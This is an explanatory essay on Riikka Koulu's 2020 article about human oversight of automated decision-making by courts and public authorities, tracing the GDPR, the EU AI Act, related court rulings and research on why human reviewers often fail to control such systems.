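# Riikka Koulu's "Proceduralizing control and discretion: Human oversight in artificial intelligence policy"

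## Koulu's question and her argument in outline

*Proceduralizing control and discretion*, by Riikka Koulu, is an article about human oversight of the software that courts and public authorities use to decide cases. It appeared in the Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law in December 2020, when the European Union was preparing its first rules on artificial intelligence. EU policy-makers wanted to allow such software on condition that a human oversaw it. Koulu doubts that this oversight will protect people as well as its advocates hope, and she tries to work out what would have to be true for it to do so.

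Koulu trained as a procedural lawyer, so she first studied how courts must reach their decisions rather than what they should decide. Her 2016 doctoral dissertation at the University of Helsinki combined procedural law with legal theory. She is now an associate professor there and directs the university's Legal Tech Lab, a research centre for law, technology and society.

### Two decisions and the terms they need

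Suppose a man applies to a benefits agency for help with his rent. Software reads his income from a public register, finds it above the limit and proposes a refusal, and a caseworker confirms the proposal. This is automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make decisions or to recommend them to a person. Koulu calls it "algorithmic decision making". Koulu is Finnish, and authorities across Finland were already using automated procedures and planning more of them to save money, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). The sharpest dispute was over systems that decide with no person directly involved. Koulu uses "algorithmisation" to mean the growing reliance of government and courts on such software and the resulting changes in how they work.

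The refusal is a legal decision because it settles what the applicant has a right to, as is a court's judgment on which parent a child will live with. For both kinds of decision, the law requires procedural safeguards, which are steps that protect the people affected, such as a hearing, written reasons or an appeal. Human oversight, which means assigning a person to monitor, review, correct or stop an automated system, could also serve as a procedural safeguard. The caseworker in the example exercises oversight if she examines the proposed refusal and could change it, but she is rubber-stamping if she merely clicks "confirm".

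Koulu's argument relies mostly on two further terms, discretion and the encounter. Discretion is the freedom that the law leaves a decision-maker to weigh the circumstances of a case. A judge in a custody dispute has a lot of discretion because legislators cannot determine in advance what is best for a particular child. The caseworker may have very little, perhaps only under a clause about exceptional hardship. The encounter is the meeting between a person seeking justice and the human who decides the case, and the person's feeling of being heard depends on it. The parents appear before a judge, whereas the applicant for rent support may never meet anyone. Koulu discusses discretion at greater length, on the ground that procedural law itself approaches cases mainly from the judge's perspective.

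### The question and the four steps

Koulu asks, "If human oversight is the solution, what is the problem?" What makes a human's part in the decision meaningful depends on the answer, because nobody can judge a safeguard without knowing the harm it should prevent. In the rent case, having a caseworker check the arithmetic is enough protection if the danger is a wrong sum, but it does nothing for the applicant if he has lost his job since the register was last updated and nobody has asked him about it.

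Her answer has four steps:

1. The spread of ADM exposes assumptions about human decision-makers that legal thought had left unspoken.
2. EU law and policy, from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation to the European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, rely on human oversight to contain the risks.
3. Research on people who supervise machines gives reason to doubt that they can do what the policy expects of them, partly because of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
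4. Automation changes discretion, reducing it or moving it away from the officials who deal with cases, and making those officials into overseers may add to the loss.

Koulu judges the policy of human oversight against the account of what humans contribute to a decision. Her conclusions are warnings, not predictions. She writes that human oversight is "in danger of becoming a value in itself" and says "it is possible" that the emphasis on it will make the loss of discretion worse.

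Koulu never defines "proceduralizing", a word in her title. The best clues to its meaning are the phrase "an empty procedural shell" in her abstract and a remark near the end about a mechanism that is easy to verify afterwards yet empty of meaning. They suggest that to proceduralize control is to replace a substantive requirement (a human must really be in control of this system) with a procedural step (a human must have looked at this output) that an agency can record as done. Proceduralizing discretion is less clear, but it probably means reducing the weighing of a case to the same recorded step. Koulu also points out that "oversight" means both watching over something and failing to notice it.

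Koulu interprets policy documents and draws on research from legal sociology, science and technology studies, organisation studies and human-computer interaction. She interviewed no officials, examined no case files and ran no experiments, so her claims about how overseers behave depend on other people's studies. Her claims about the future of oversight were forecasts when she made them in 2020. She asks for empirical research on everyday decision-making in courts and agencies, which her own argument needs.

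### Automation as a mirror

Koulu starts from the poor state of courts and agencies, which face budget cuts and long delays, guide citizens badly, and wear their officials down. Reformers often propose digital technology as the solution. Following the American legal scholar Julie Cohen, Koulu does not take a side at this point. She argues that the ways of resolving disputes need not stay as they are, but that one has to know what a procedure does before replacing it. She also sees no reason to assume that software would make dispute resolution fairer or more efficient.

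It is hard to say what a person contributes to a legal decision, and the image of the mirror is meant to explain why. As long as only people could decide cases, lawyers had no need to spell this out. A rule that "the judge" must hear both parties and give reasons only makes sense if the judge can listen, weigh what they say and answer for the result. Once software might do the judge's work, lawyers have to say what they would miss, and this assumption becomes visible. Koulu calls humans "the implicit medium of law" because legal institutions and procedures developed around human tasks and abilities, though legal texts seldom mention this.

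One piece of Koulu's evidence is weaker than she suggests. A study annexed to the ethical charter on AI in the courts, published by the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, mentions the right to a "natural judge". Koulu takes this as a link between the right to a judge and natural persons. In continental legal usage, however, the natural judge is the court that the law designates in advance, rather than one chosen for a particular case, so the phrase has little to do with whether the judge is human. The charter's broader concern that AI should not undermine access to a judge supports her point better.

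To say what people fear from automation, Koulu borrows a classification from the legal scholar Karen Yeung's *Why worry about decision-making by machine?* (2019), which sorts the concerns into three groups:

- Concerns about process: whether the person affected can understand and contest the decision, whether anyone gives reasons, and whether the treatment is dehumanising.
- Concerns about outcome: above all discriminatory decisions and the deepening of existing inequalities.
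- Concerns about predictive personalisation, the use of data to foresee what individuals will do and to tailor services to them, which brings mass surveillance and the steering of behaviour.

Yeung adds that the harms accumulate and are collective, falling on groups, on society as a whole, and on later generations, to whom the present one owes a working system of legal protection. Such harms are hard to describe in legal doctrine built around the individual claimant. In the rent example, a successful appeal corrects one refusal, but the same fault may remain in thousands of other files where nobody appeals. This is a serious problem for oversight, though Koulu does not draw the connection, because a caseworker who sees one file at a time is poorly placed to notice a pattern that exists only across files. Koulu borrows these concerns from Yeung, who writes about fully automated systems, whereas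 oversight puts a person back in. That may ease some of the process concerns, and Koulu wants to know how far.

The German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as an "ideal type", a deliberately purified model against which to compare real offices. In that model, power runs down a hierarchy, written rules are supreme, and discipline and control hold the staff to them. Koulu, who cites Ida Koivisto's working paper *Thinking inside the box* (2020) for the comparison, sees algorithmisation as a step closer to this model, since a program applies its rules to the letter and is meant to remove human error and bias. If people wanted only legal certainty from a decision, they should welcome this. That many are uneasy suggests to her that they also value common sense applied to the case at hand, which the ideal type leaves out. Yeung similarly argues that removing humans also removes the virtues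 that soften rigid rules.

Koulu cites the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy for the idea that pauses and apparent redundancies in court procedure give judges time to think, so a designer who removes them as waste may remove part of the judging. This is a conjecture, and neither slowness nor redundancy is valuable merely because it is old. But it illustrates Koulu's practical worry that reformers will discard parts of fair procedure because they did not recognise them as such.

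The mirror can show what lawyers have taken for granted, but not that they were right to do so. Koulu's wording doesn't keep these claims separate. In places she reports that law "perceives" the human decision-maker as essential, while in others she writes of "the necessary human element". Her conclusions fit the more modest claim. She recommends that designers look past the tasks humans perform and automate the objectives and functions behind them, which would be pointless if only a human could ever fulfil them. She also grants that the encounter does not always matter and that institutions can simulate it up to a point. The first step of her argument therefore identifies things that might be lost, but leaves open which of them require a person.

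### What the companion article had already shown

Koulu's question about solution and problem came out of her earlier article *Human Control over Automation* (2020), a close reading of EU policy on AI published in the European Journal of Legal Studies in April of that year. The article takes its method from the policy theorist Carol Bacchi, who holds that any proposed remedy contains a view of what is wrong. Bacchi's *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* (2012) gives the example of a policy of training women to improve their chances of promotion, which implies that their lack of training holds them back. The analyst works backwards from the remedy, asks what it assumes and what it leaves out, and then asks the same questions of her own proposals.

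Koulu applied this to three documents: the Commission's strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) by an expert group set up by the Commission, and the Commission's communication *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). On the surface, the problem is a lack of trust and accountability and, in the guidelines, also a threat to human autonomy. Koulu worked back from the proposed remedy, human control, and found a further assumption that the danger comes from the technology itself. Her evidence is largely grammatical. AI systems are the subjects of active verbs: they "display intelligent behavior", take actions, and need data to improve. The developers who choose the methods and the organisations that use the systems hardly appear. People appear only in the abstract, as controllers or as holders of an autonomy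 that is at risk.

Koulu traces this opposition of human and machine to the Fitts list of 1951, named after the American psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited the report on air traffic control in which it appeared. The list divides abilities between the two sides, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce all eleven entries, here shortened:

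| Humans do better | Machines of 1951 do better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, with great and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Long-term storage and timely recall | Deductive reasoning and computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

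On a literal reading, a designer gives each task to either the human or the machine, whichever does it better. Later researchers objected that people and machines work jointly and change each other's performance, so a designer cannot assign tasks as if the two were separate. Koulu complains that the EU documents reproduce the old division and ignore the later research. The 1951 report was more careful than its reputation suggests. De Winter and Dodou point out that its authors said they could not foresee what future machines would do, and that they already saw some of the difficulties automation creates for the people who supervise it.

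Koulu's reading of the EU documents is persuasive about their language but less so about their content. She writes that they imply human control is enough for ethical AI. Yet the guidelines list oversight as one of seven requirements, and a passage she quotes at length requires more testing and stricter governance where humans can exercise less oversight. The same passage counts intervention during a system's design as a form of oversight, so the documents do give design some attention. Her criticism holds, however, where the passage doesn't specify who must intervene, with what expertise and on what grounds. Others have since taken up the point about abstraction. Universiteit Leiden's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026) reports that Koivisto, in a lecture at Leiden in April 2026, spoke of "new humans" in European technology regulation, abstract figures who are neither natural persons nor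 civil servants.

The companion article ends with a suspicion that the December article takes up. If people supervise machines badly and policy-makers keep prescribing supervision, the human in the loop may be there to make the decision look legitimate, whether or not that person controls anything. Koulu thought the matter urgent because all three documents were still voluntary guidance. She argued that once a legislature turns oversight into rights and duties, lawyers will debate how to interpret the requirement, and it will be much harder to ask whether it works.

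## How EU law and policy make oversight a procedural safeguard

Koulu begins her account of the law with the one binding rule the EU already had for automated decisions, whereas the companion article dealt with non-binding guidance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by software if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit clearly has such an effect.

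### How a human makes automation lawful

Article 22 looks like a ban, and the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, read it as one in its 2018 guidelines. On that reading, the article protects people whether or not they invoke it. But under its three exceptions, an organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Koulu thinks these exceptions are broad enough to make the ban much less important. For public authorities, the exception for national law matters most, because a state can authorise its own automated decisions by law.

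Under the GDPR, a human can make automation lawful in two ways. If a person takes part in the decision, it no longer rests "solely" on automated processing and Article 22 does not apply. If nobody takes part but an exception covers the decision, the organisation must offer safeguards, chiefly a right to human intervention. For decisions based on contract or consent, the regulation lists that right along with the rights to state one's view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it leaves the safeguards to the legislature, though under the guidelines the same three rights are a minimum. This is why Koulu writes that the GDPR gives oversight an intrinsic value as a mechanism that justifies automated processing.

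Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on the outcome, the decision remains solely automated, so Article 22 still applies to the rent refusal when the caseworker merely clicks "confirm".

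This test is stricter than Koulu's talk of an empty shell might suggest, but it does not separate a reviewer's authority and competence from her actual influence. An agency can prove the first two, which belong to the post, with a job description and a training certificate, while influence shows only in the outcomes of cases. The guidelines do not specify how closely a reviewer must look, or how often she would have to depart from the software, before her influence counts as real.

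### The Commission's plans of February 2020

In February 2020 the European Commission published two documents that extended human oversight beyond data protection. Koulu reads one of them, the *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), as treating AI mainly as a matter of defective products. The report focuses on the "black box", a system whose workings outsiders cannot see, and considers requiring developers to disclose design parameters and information about their datasets after an accident. It also suggests that legislation might require human oversight throughout a system's life. Koulu accepts that the EU must keep to problems within its powers, but objects that this approach leaves out harms that accumulate across society and what labour, tax, competition and procedural law could contribute. The comparison with defective products also fits poorly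 when, for example, an agency refuses someone rent support.

The White Paper on AI came closer to courts and agencies. In it the European Commission proposed binding requirements for high-risk applications, which it identified by a double test: both the sector and the particular use must involve significant risks. Its examples of relevant public-sector areas included asylum, the judiciary and social security. Oversight was one of six kinds of requirement, beside rules on matters such as training data, record-keeping and accuracy, and the Commission described four forms that it might take:

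1. **Approval before effect.** The output has no effect until a human has reviewed and validated it. Only a human, for example, may refuse an application for social security benefits.
2. **Review afterwards.** The output takes effect at once, but a human can intervene later. An AI system may reject a credit card application, provided that human review is possible.
3. **Monitoring during operation.** A human watches the system and can deactivate it, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
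4. **Limits built into the design.** Developers constrain the system in advance. A driverless car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable, or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead.

Koulu slightly misreports the Commission's last example. She says the car hands control to a human, but in the Commission's version it stops or keeps its distance by itself. The difference matters for her argument because it means the Commission's idea of human oversight included cases where no human is present when the system acts. The person who oversees the car is an engineer who wrote a rule months earlier. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency could claim human oversight for a program that checks two registers before refusing anyone.

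The forms of oversight also protect people at different moments. If a caseworker must approve decisions before they take effect, the rent applicant avoids a wrong refusal as long as the caseworker catches it. If review comes afterwards, he goes without the money until someone reviews his case, and he may have to know that he can ask for this. Monitoring might detect a sudden rise in refusals but would be unlikely to detect his. The Commission said that the right form would depend on the use and its effects, and left the choice open.

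### What the plans left out, and why they appealed anyway

Koulu concludes that the emerging policy concentrated on checks before deployment and neglected what happens once a decision has gone wrong. The European Commission's White Paper largely supports her conclusion. It explained at some length how testing, inspection and certification might work before a system reached the market, but it gave only one sentence to judicial redress for people harmed by AI, saying that redress should be effective. It also planned for authorities to monitor and test systems in use, though such inspections would not reopen an individual's case. However, the White Paper was a consultation paper, so it could not be expected to contain finished rules on appeals.

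Her more fundamental criticism is that the documents rely on oversight as the main protection after deployment, yet leave open what has to happen between the system and the overseer for that protection to be meaningful. The Commission specified when a human should act but not what the human should do, such as whether a caseworker must read the whole file, telephone the applicant, or reach an independent view before seeing the system's proposal.

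Koulu gives three reasons why policy-makers chose human oversight even though it has so little content. First, legal institutions already work through human decision-makers, so a human overseer requires no new way of thinking about those institutions. Second, oversight is fairly easy to build into both software and legislation, since a designer adds a screen and a button, and a legislator adds a clause. Third, digital traces and metadata can show afterwards that a person was in the loop and pressed the button or ticked the box.

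Koulu sees record-keeping as the point where oversight risks becoming an empty formality. But records can also help detect this. A log showing that a caseworker confirmed four hundred refusals in one afternoon is fairly good evidence of rubber-stamping. Whether such records are used to detect empty oversight or merely to certify it depends on who examines them and what they look for.

### The Court on scores and reviewers

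In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice addressed the question of humans who make decisions in name only in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses personal data to score how likely someone is to repay a debt. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and maintained that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

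The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the lender would usually not know how the score was calculated.

The judgment matters to Koulu's argument because the court looked past the person at the end of the chain to what effectively determined the result. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read it as requiring human involvement that is significant and capable of influencing the outcome. That goes somewhat further than the ruling, which concerned a score that one company passes to another and did not define "strongly". The reasoning plausibly extends to an agency whose own software proposes refusals, though that is a different case.

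An earlier judgment, on the screening of air passengers' data (C-817/19), deals more directly with what a reviewer must do. EU law required officials to individually check any passenger the software flagged. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the Court held that member states must give those officials clear and precise rules to guide and support the review. For this one kind of screening, the judgment supplies part of the content that Koulu found missing.

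### The AI Act, duty by duty

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems and binds mainly the provider, the company or body that develops a system or has it developed. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. They must enable the people assigned to oversight to do the following:

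- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 binds the deployer, in this case the benefits agency. Mir (2024), in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, goes through its duties as they would affect a public authority, and the main ones compare with the plans of 2020 as follows:

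| Duty under Article 26 | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use and report malfunctions | A continuing duty after the system is in place |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | An answer to who must oversee |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data | Some protection against faults that run across many files |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Evidence for a later challenge |
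| Inform workers who will be exposed to the system | Notice to staff, though not to applicants |
| Register the use in an EU database (public authorities only) | A way for outsiders to learn that the system exists |
| Tell people that the system takes, or helps to take, decisions about them | A reason to ask questions |

An agency can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a genuine human decision-maker, but this does not exempt it from the AI Act's duties, which apply whenever the system materially influences the decision, whoever formally takes it. Mir considers this criterion correct because of automation bias.

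The Act goes well beyond the White Paper on redress. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. Mir argues that a public authority must include this explanation in its statement of reasons without waiting for a request. Article 85 adds a right to complain to the supervising authority, although a complaint serves to control the system rather than to correct the decision about the complainant. These rights came from the European Parliament. The words "affected person" did not appear in the articles of the Commission's 2021 proposal, which suggests that Koulu had read the Commission correctly a year earlier.

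The AI Act still leaves largely open what must happen between the human and the system. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, and an official who could reverse a refusal but never does may satisfy every item. The Act prescribes a specific review for one type of system, remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The White Paper gave the example of a benefit refusal that only a human may issue, but this did not become a general rule. As Mir notes, the oversight duties cover both fully and partly automated decisions, so Article 22 of the GDPR and national law determine whether an agency may leave the caseworker out. The Act is firmer about courts, at least in its recitals, where judicial decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

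Corrêa and colleagues also find the division of labour between provider and deployer awkward. The provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing the office in which people will use them, and the Act does not require the two to work out the measures together before first use. The Act concentrates on technical measures such as interfaces and includes little on how an organisation should arrange the work. They list too little time, poor training and a lack of formal authority among the usual reasons supervision fails. Article 26 expressly covers training and authority. It covers time only if time counts as part of the "necessary support" that deployers must give their overseers, and an agency with a backlog has an incentive not to read it that way.

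More basically, the Act covers only AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that executes rules written entirely by people. The program in the rent example, which compares an income with a limit, would probably fall outside it. Articles 14 and 26 would apply if the agency instead used a system trained on past cases to assess eligibility. Koulu was concerned with both kinds of automated decision. The simpler kind can still produce thousands of wrong refusals, and Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule for it.

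### Later dates, and an attempt to change Article 22

As of early December 2026, no agency has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, migration and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the aim as a simpler Act with the same level of protection. The 2024 text had already given public authorities until August 2030 for systems they were already using, a period that Mir thought debatable. The gaps that the Act is meant to fill therefore remain in practice, and nobody can yet observe whether agencies will treat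 the duties as more than a checklist.

The version of Article 22 that Koulu analysed is still the law, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite it in a separate package on data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states dropped the change from a draft of their first compromise text. The member states settled their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but still had to negotiate with the Parliament (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

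### Two verdicts from public law

Lawyers who study public authorities disagree about how much the Act achieves. Mir, an administrative lawyer in Barcelona, admits that colleagues may find it disappointing at first because it borrows its method from product safety, covers few systems, and lets most providers assess their own compliance. But he calls it "a remarkable step forward". Apart from uses tied to products, most of the high-risk uses it lists involve public authorities, and these decisions are among the most serious that people face, such as those on asylum or basic benefits. An authority that commissions a tailor-made system counts as its provider and cannot shift responsibility to the contractor. Mir doubts that the EU had the power to go much further with national authorities, and he stresses that member states may add their own safeguards, including a ban on fully automating certain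 decisions.

Koulu herself was less satisfied when she returned to the subject in *User accounts* (Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson, 2024). The paper examines the words "user" and "deployer", which came into the Act from technology and have no settled meaning in public law. The Act places the same duties on private and public bodies, so a benefits agency is a deployer just as a bank is, although the agency exercises public power over the applicant and the bank does not. Koivisto and colleagues argue that the new figure of the user or deployer complicates the relation between authority and citizen, that citizens are "mainly excluded" from these concepts, and that this may make it unclear who holds power over whom. They also expect courts to have trouble interpreting words taken out of their original setting.

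The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Mir agrees that the Act does not take an administrative lawyer's approach, and Articles 85 and 86 do give the citizen a small, late place in it. They disagree mainly over whether duties designed for products can serve the purposes of public law. Mir thinks they can support it, for example when the explanation of the system's role becomes part of the reasons an authority must already give. That depends on national courts connecting the two duties, and the imported vocabulary will not help them do so.

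The purpose of oversight has also shifted. Corrêa and colleagues point out that earlier policy and much of the literature, including Koulu, tied oversight to human autonomy, whereas Article 14 aims it at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This aim was not entirely new, because the European Commission's White Paper had already named both autonomy and "other adverse effects". Still, the Act gives a more definite answer to Koulu's question about what problem oversight is meant to solve, and one that can be checked. A person's autonomy is hard to measure, but if overseers are there to prevent wrongful refusals, one can find out how many they prevent.

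## Why a human reviewer may not control the system

Koulu expects overseers to prevent fewer wrong decisions than the policy assumes. She writes that humans "generally perform badly as supervisors of automated technical systems", a firmer claim than most of her conclusions. She supports it with a few works from psychology, sociology and science studies, most of which she discusses in a single sentence. These works describe quite different failures, and some support her claim better than others.

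### What can go wrong with an overseer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge ("Lisa" in Koulu's text) described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest. They also ask the operator to check that the machine works properly, although they installed it because it does the job better than the operator. The operator cannot follow the computer's work in real time and can therefore only judge whether its results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes the passage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

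In a benefits agency, the software might decide the simple applications and pass the complicated ones to a caseworker. She would still have to vouch for the simple decisions without working them out herself, and after a few years she might be too out of practice to notice an odd figure.

Koulu also mentions boredom and alert fatigue, which arise under opposite conditions. Boredom sets in when a system rarely fails, and the person watching it stops expecting it to fail. Alert fatigue sets in when a system raises so many warnings, most of them harmless, that staff dismiss them by habit. A designer who adds warnings to keep a bored reviewer awake may therefore cause alert fatigue.

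The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest the controls takes the blame when a system she could barely influence goes wrong. Her taking the blame protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators faulted both the driver and a system design that did too little to keep her attentive. The case is not a pure example, because the driver had clearly neglected her job, but it shows how easily she could have taken all the blame. A caseworker can be blamed for a refusal in a similar way, because the log proves that she confirmed it.

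Koulu's other two sources have less to do with caseworkers. Charles Perrow (whom the article calls "John") argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where a fault in one part spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. An overseer added to such a system may catch some faults but cannot make it safe. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, wrote of "human pretensions of control" over technology, and Koulu draws on her for the idea that such control can be a performance. This idea is the closest to Koulu's own fear of an empty procedure. But Jasanoff's essay is about how citizens might take part in governing science, so it offers a way of thinking about oversight rather than evidence about how reviewers perform.

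### A day's review in invented figures

A reviewer can examine every case and still make the results worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a caseworker reviews 200 proposed decisions in an eight-hour day, an average of 2.4 minutes each without breaks. The software got 10 of them wrong, and she corrects 3 but misses 7. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 190 correct proposals, or about 4. The office now issues about 11 wrong decisions instead of the 10 it would have issued without her, even though every case is logged as reviewed.

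Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong proposals than she spoils right ones. If the software gets *E* of *N* decisions wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *f* of the right ones, then:

final errors = *E*(1 − *c*) + *f*(*N* − *E*)

Review therefore helps when *cE* is greater than *f*(*N* − *E*). In the example there are 19 right proposals for every wrong one, so *c* must be more than 19 times *f*. A caseworker who overturns 2% of the right proposals has to catch more than 38% of the wrong ones before she does any good. Other figures give other results:

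| What changes | Wrong proposals | Corrected | Right ones overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| She overturns only 1% of right proposals | 10 | 3 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| She catches 6 of the 10 errors | 10 | 6 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| The software is worse | 40 | 12 | 3.2 | 31.2 |
| The software is better | 2 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The same caseworker removes about nine errors when reviewing a poor system but more than doubles the number of errors when reviewing a good one. So as software improves, a reviewer has to get better at telling correct results from incorrect ones just to avoid making the results worse.

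But this count gives all errors equal weight, and there are legal reasons to distinguish between them. If all 200 proposals are refusals, her three corrections give rent support to people entitled to it, while her four mistakes give it to people who are not. No applicant is worse off because of her, although the agency pays out too much. If the proposals included both refusals and awards, some of her mistakes would turn correct awards into wrongful refusals. Even in this small example, whether she is useful depends on what problem oversight is supposed to solve, which is the question Koulu raises.

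### From cockpits to case files

Much of the research behind Koulu's doubts comes from aviation and industrial control rooms, and Perrow's theory is probably the part that applies least to legal decisions. A rent application does not have to be settled in seconds, and an appeal can stop a wrong refusal before it does all its damage. Legal decisions become more tightly coupled when several agencies use the same faulty register or one refusal automatically triggers another, but that depends on how the state connects its systems.

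Errors are also harder to see than a crash, because a wrongly refused applicant may simply go away. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that no standard outside the legal procedure can establish that a judicial decision was correct, so the only test is another legal procedure. When an appeal court reverses a custody judgment, that shows only that a second set of judges disagreed with the first. The point is weaker for the rent case, where someone can check the applicant's income against his payslips, but it applies again once the decision depends on whether his hardship is "exceptional".

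Aviation also shows that evidence that people supervise machines badly can be a reason to remove the people, which is awkward for Koulu. Laux (2023) writes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that the industry increasingly limited manual control because of safety concerns. Some manufacturers chose "hard" automation, which can override the pilot, and others chose "soft" automation, which the pilot can override.

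Bainbridge's point about attention and practice seems likely to hold in any office, and there are relevant cases from public administration. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had declared, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers would also be expected to agree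 often with a good tool, so this figure alone is weak evidence of poor oversight. The Polish and Australian cases are stronger evidence because they show why reviewers did not use their powers.

### What studies of reviewers have found

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reached a harsher conclusion than Koulu did. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, 20 of which restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggested people could not reliably perform the oversight these policies expected. He also argued that the policies gave governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. Koulu had raised this as a danger, but Green presented it as a finding about existing policy.

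The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has since tested human oversight in an experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

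The researchers assigned the professionals to three conditions:

- 460 decided without software.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the last two groups which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were still no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. They generally followed neither very closely. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

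The advice still changed whom they chose. Without software, they somewhat favoured women. The fair system removed this tendency, but the generic one led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences mattered equally in all three groups. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they represented their employer's perspective, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

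This supports Koulu's conclusion but complicates one of her reasons for it. She lists automation bias among the causes of poor supervision, but Gaudeul and colleagues observed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would be better. Oversight failed to prevent discrimination even though the overseers were willing to reject the software's advice. The experiment is limited evidence about public authorities, because the participants worked in the private sector, played for a few euros, and didn't have to justify their choices to the person who lost. The software was also a modest statistical model, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the psychological research, notes that people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as systems become more advanced.

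Medicine offers clearer examples of automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations paired with limited, easily understood explanations led to significantly worse choices, which suggests that a simple explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing.

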